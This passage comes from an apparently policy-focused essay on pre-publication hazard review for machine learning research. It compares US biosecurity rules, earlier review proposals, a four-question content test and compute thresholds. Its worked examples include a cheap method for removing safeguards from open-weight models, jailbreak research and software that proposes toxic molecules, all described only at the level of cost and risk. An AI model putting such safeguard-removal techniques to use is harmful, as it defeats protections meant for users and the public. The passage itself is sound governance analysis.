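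Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to explain how they would apply these rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still told institutions to watch for the agencies' guidance.

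The policy still largely excludes purely computational research, but it covers proposals to make an agent designed on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House chose to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning funding for it. A separate policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check customers and the sequences they order. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of design tools.

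This makes some sense in biology, where someone still has to physically produce what was designed and a supplier can refuse the order. A reader can run a method for removing a model's safeguards on a rented computer without any similar check, so publication may be the last point at which anyone can intervene.

### Proposals for machine learning

Several authors have tried to decide which machine learning results need caution. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) suggests rating the size of the potential harm, how soon it could happen, how easily people can get the knowledge, how much skill they need to use it, and whether anyone would foresee or notice the misuse. It also asks whether the damage would be permanent and whether anyone could trace its source, but it doesn't say which combination of ratings should lead to a review.

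His scale of availability is easier to use. It has eight levels, from a bare idea through pseudocode and a detailed paper to trained models, source code and a finished product. An author can publish the finding but withhold the software, which may be enough of a precaution if few people have the skills to reproduce it.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed a numerical trigger. Each possible risk has a weight for its severity, and each reviewer gives it a score from 0 to 5 for its likelihood. The paper's total is

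risk score = average across reviewers of the sum of (weight × likelihood).

If the total exceeds a number fixed in advance, editors can reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter conditions. The institute didn't choose the number.

Averaging reviewers' scores could hide the papers that most need review. Suppose the cut-off is 20 and a paper has one grave risk with a weight of 10. One of three reviewers knows the subject and rates the risk's likelihood 5, while the others see no danger and rate it 0. The average weighted score is about 17, so the paper passes without review. Another paper with five minor risks, each with a weight of 2 and a likelihood of 3, would score 30 and go to review. Editors could avoid missing the first paper by acting on any single high score, but they would then get more false alarms.

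The institute also wanted publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers and the reasons for each rejection, so that outsiders could check for bias. But an attacker could learn what to look for from the entries on papers rejected as dangerous.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted the seven effects to language models. They replaced making a vaccine less effective with outpacing fact-checking tools and watermarks. They replaced changing the range of hosts a virus can infect with increasing the range of people who can misuse a model, because models are easy to copy. But they applied the categories to language models in general and concluded that all research on these models counts as dual-use research of concern. If that conclusion were used to trigger review, it would select a study of a chatbot's grammar as well as a jailbreak.

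Most newer work covers only one kind of research. The workshop behind the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), co-chaired by an editor at *Science*, considered criteria for weighing the benefits and risks of computational biology. RAND's index covers only biological tools, and the scales that Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum drafted in 2026 cover only jailbreaks.

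| Proposal | What leads to closer review | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | Ratings of harm, timing, access, skill and awareness | No cut-off |
| Montreal AI Ethics Institute | An average risk score above a set number | Uninformed reviewers can outvote an expert |
| Grinbaum and Adomaitis | Research on powerful generative models | Selects most language-model research |
| RAND's index | A biological tool's potential for misuse, maturity and availability | Assesses tools that already exist |
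| The 2026 jailbreak scales | Capability gained by an attacker | Covers only jailbreaks |

### Four questions about a paper

A test that covers all these kinds of research can borrow from each proposal. Authors could answer four questions about a draft, and somebody outside the project could check the answers:

1. What could a reader do with the paper that they couldn't do before?
2. What would it cost them, in compute, money and skill?
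3. Against which people or systems could they use it?
4. Could anyone repair the weakness after publication?

If the new ability couldn't contribute to serious harm, the test ends at the first question. Otherwise, the paper goes to a reviewer if the ability is easy to reuse, if the targets are numerous or important, or if nobody could repair the weakness. The paper's benefits don't affect whether it is reviewed, but the reviewer considers them when deciding whether to suggest changes.

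The test gives different results from a trigger of 10^25 operations. Four example papers illustrate this: a cheap method for removing safeguards from open-weight models, a training method that is three times as efficient, software that proposes toxic molecules, and a very large weather model. The compute figures for the first and third are the earlier estimates for the fine-tuning example and the Urbina exercise. The weather model is hypothetical, and training it would cost about $37.5 million at the rental price assumed earlier.

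| | Removing safeguards | Efficient training | Toxic molecules | Weather model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used | 4.8 × 10^16 | 10^21 | 6.9 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^25 |
| New ability | Getting answers the models refuse | Training an equal model with a third of the compute | Finding candidate poisons | Better forecasts |
| Cost of reuse | Cents for a small model | Millions of dollars for a large model | Under $100, then laboratory work | Little, if the model is public |
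| Targets | Whatever the unlocked model helps to attack | None directly | People | None |
| Repair | Impossible for downloaded copies | Impossible to withdraw the idea | Impossible once the software is public | Not needed |
| Content test | Review | Unclear | Review | No review |
| 10^25 trigger | No review | No review | No review | Review |

The triggers give different results for three of the papers. They give the same result for the efficient training method only if the content test does not flag it for review. I chose the papers to show these differences, so the proportion with different results is not meaningful.

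Both triggers would select a paper that releases a new general-purpose model trained with 10^26 operations. The compute trigger has an advantage there, because the authors may not yet be able to answer the first question. An answer of "We don't know" should be enough reason to review a large general-purpose model, and training compute is a reasonable sign of when that answer matters.

The answers also depend on what is released with a paper. A chemist learns fairly little from a paper on toxic molecules that only describes the idea, but working software lets a less skilled reader start at once. A method for unlocking one weak model may give people nothing they couldn't find in a textbook, in which case the test would end at the first question.

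The workload looks manageable. Checking the answers for the 11,600 papers a year in the earlier example, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,900 hours, roughly one full-time job. If 116 of the papers are hazardous, as before, and checkers flag 80% of those and 4% of the rest, reviewers would read about 550 papers to find 93 hazardous ones. Under the compute trigger, they read 2,900 to find 29. The 80% and 4% are assumptions, though, and if checkers did no better than chance, the content test would be no better than picking papers at random.

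### A paper with restricted details

One recent paper shows that authors and a journal can decide what to release based on a paper's content. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) studied how well DNA suppliers' screening detects AI-designed sequences. *Science* published the findings, but the authors withheld some of the data and code from the public version.

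The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, controls access to the withheld material, which it sorts into tiers by hazard. Researchers apply to IBBIS for access, and it considers their identity, affiliation and planned use. Those it approves sign a use agreement before they receive anything. Under the arrangement, material can be released later if the danger passes, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS can't continue.

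None of these decisions depended on how much compute the study used. The arrangement required authors who were willing to withhold material, a journal that agreed, and an organisation able to judge applicants for years. It would be hard to copy for many jailbreaks, because authors can publish a paper's conclusions without its dataset, but if an attack consists of one cleverly worded request, describing it properly may give it away.

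### Vague criteria and divided reviewers

Content tests need words like "serious" and "plausible", which people interpret differently. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that earlier US guidance asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of damage. They think such language helps explain why the recommendations had little lasting effect on science. The 2026 policy is somewhat clearer. Its test is whether experts would expect an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Experts could still disagree about what counts as trivial.

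DNA suppliers faced a similar problem in 2026. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described a standard that would require them, from 13 October, to identify dangerous sequences by their function instead of their resemblance to listed ones. Less than two weeks before that date, the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance. A test for machine learning papers would need worked examples from the start, including papers that don't need review.

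Even clear criteria wouldn't make reviewers agree. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, gave 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. The committees were judging scientific quality, which reviewers do all the time. Predicting misuse is probably harder. This is a good reason to use the content test only to choose papers for a closer look, and to let one well-founded concern be enough to trigger it.

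NeurIPS also ran an ethics review in 2020, when it received 9,467 submissions and required authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. Ethics reviewers examined 13 papers that technical reviewers had flagged and that seemed likely to be accepted, and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds. This shows that a large conference can review content without stopping much research, although such low numbers could mean that the technical reviewers missed papers they should have flagged. The reviews covered other matters, such as privacy and bias, so the figures don't measure how many submissions were hazardous.

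Machine learning researchers may be more willing to accept review than the objections suggest. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading conferences, and reported in 2021 that a strong majority wanted machine learning institutions to assess potential harms before publication. We can't infer from this general support how many would accept a delay to their own papers, and the survey took place in 2019, before language models were in wide use.

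### Delay and preprints

In June 2025, the NIH suspended funding for certain gain-of-function projects in biology until a new policy was in place, according to a University of Maine summary of the notice. Seventeen months later, the flagged projects were still waiting, mainly because officials hadn't finished the rules. A machine learning review should therefore have its criteria and reviewers ready before anyone has to use it.

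A working system would be faster, but a 90-day review is still a long time in machine learning. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepted that its proposals would slow publication and thought this might improve the quality of papers. Much of a review could happen during the months a conference already takes to reach a decision. But many authors post a preprint before then, and rejecting the paper on ethical grounds doesn't remove the preprint. Review therefore has to happen before the preprint is posted, which in practice means at the author's university or company.

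Those institutions may have little reason to do it. The life-sciences policy works through federal funding, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that most major developers of language models don't rely on government money. Conferences could ask authors to confirm that somebody outside the project had answered the four questions before any version went online. Authors who confirmed this falsely could lose their place at the conference. This would influence researchers who need conference papers for their careers, but not a hobbyist or a company that publishes on its own website.

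Restraint by one group can also fail because another group releases something similar. Hagendorff noted in 2019 that while OpenAI and others were holding back their full-size models, public websites already offered comparable services, including one that wrote fake news on any topic. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute considered the related risk that rejected research would circulate underground without criticism from other scientists, but thought this unlikely because researchers want recognised publications. Preprints weaken this argument, since a paper can win readers and citations without being accepted by a conference. Withholding details is therefore most useful when others would take a long time to reproduce them, or when defenders need only a few weeks to prepare.

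### Efficiency papers

The content test works least well on efficiency papers. Its first question has nearly the same answer for all of them, which is that a reader can train an equally good model with less compute. Nobody can say who will use the saving, or for what. The question about repair doesn't separate the papers either, because nobody can withdraw a published idea.

A reviewer could look only at papers that claim a large gain, say more than threefold. That rule would have selected the transformer paper, with its roughly 23-fold saving over an earlier translation system. But it is hard to see what a reviewer in 2017 should have recommended. The paper was about translation, the dangerous uses were years away, and keeping the design secret would have held back much useful work.

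The same rule would miss gains that build up slowly. If ten papers each make training 20% more efficient and the gains multiply, together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about six. A reviewer reading them one at a time would have no good reason to stop any of them. A regulator could instead measure the combined gain each year and adjust the rules for models, without asking researchers to withhold anything.
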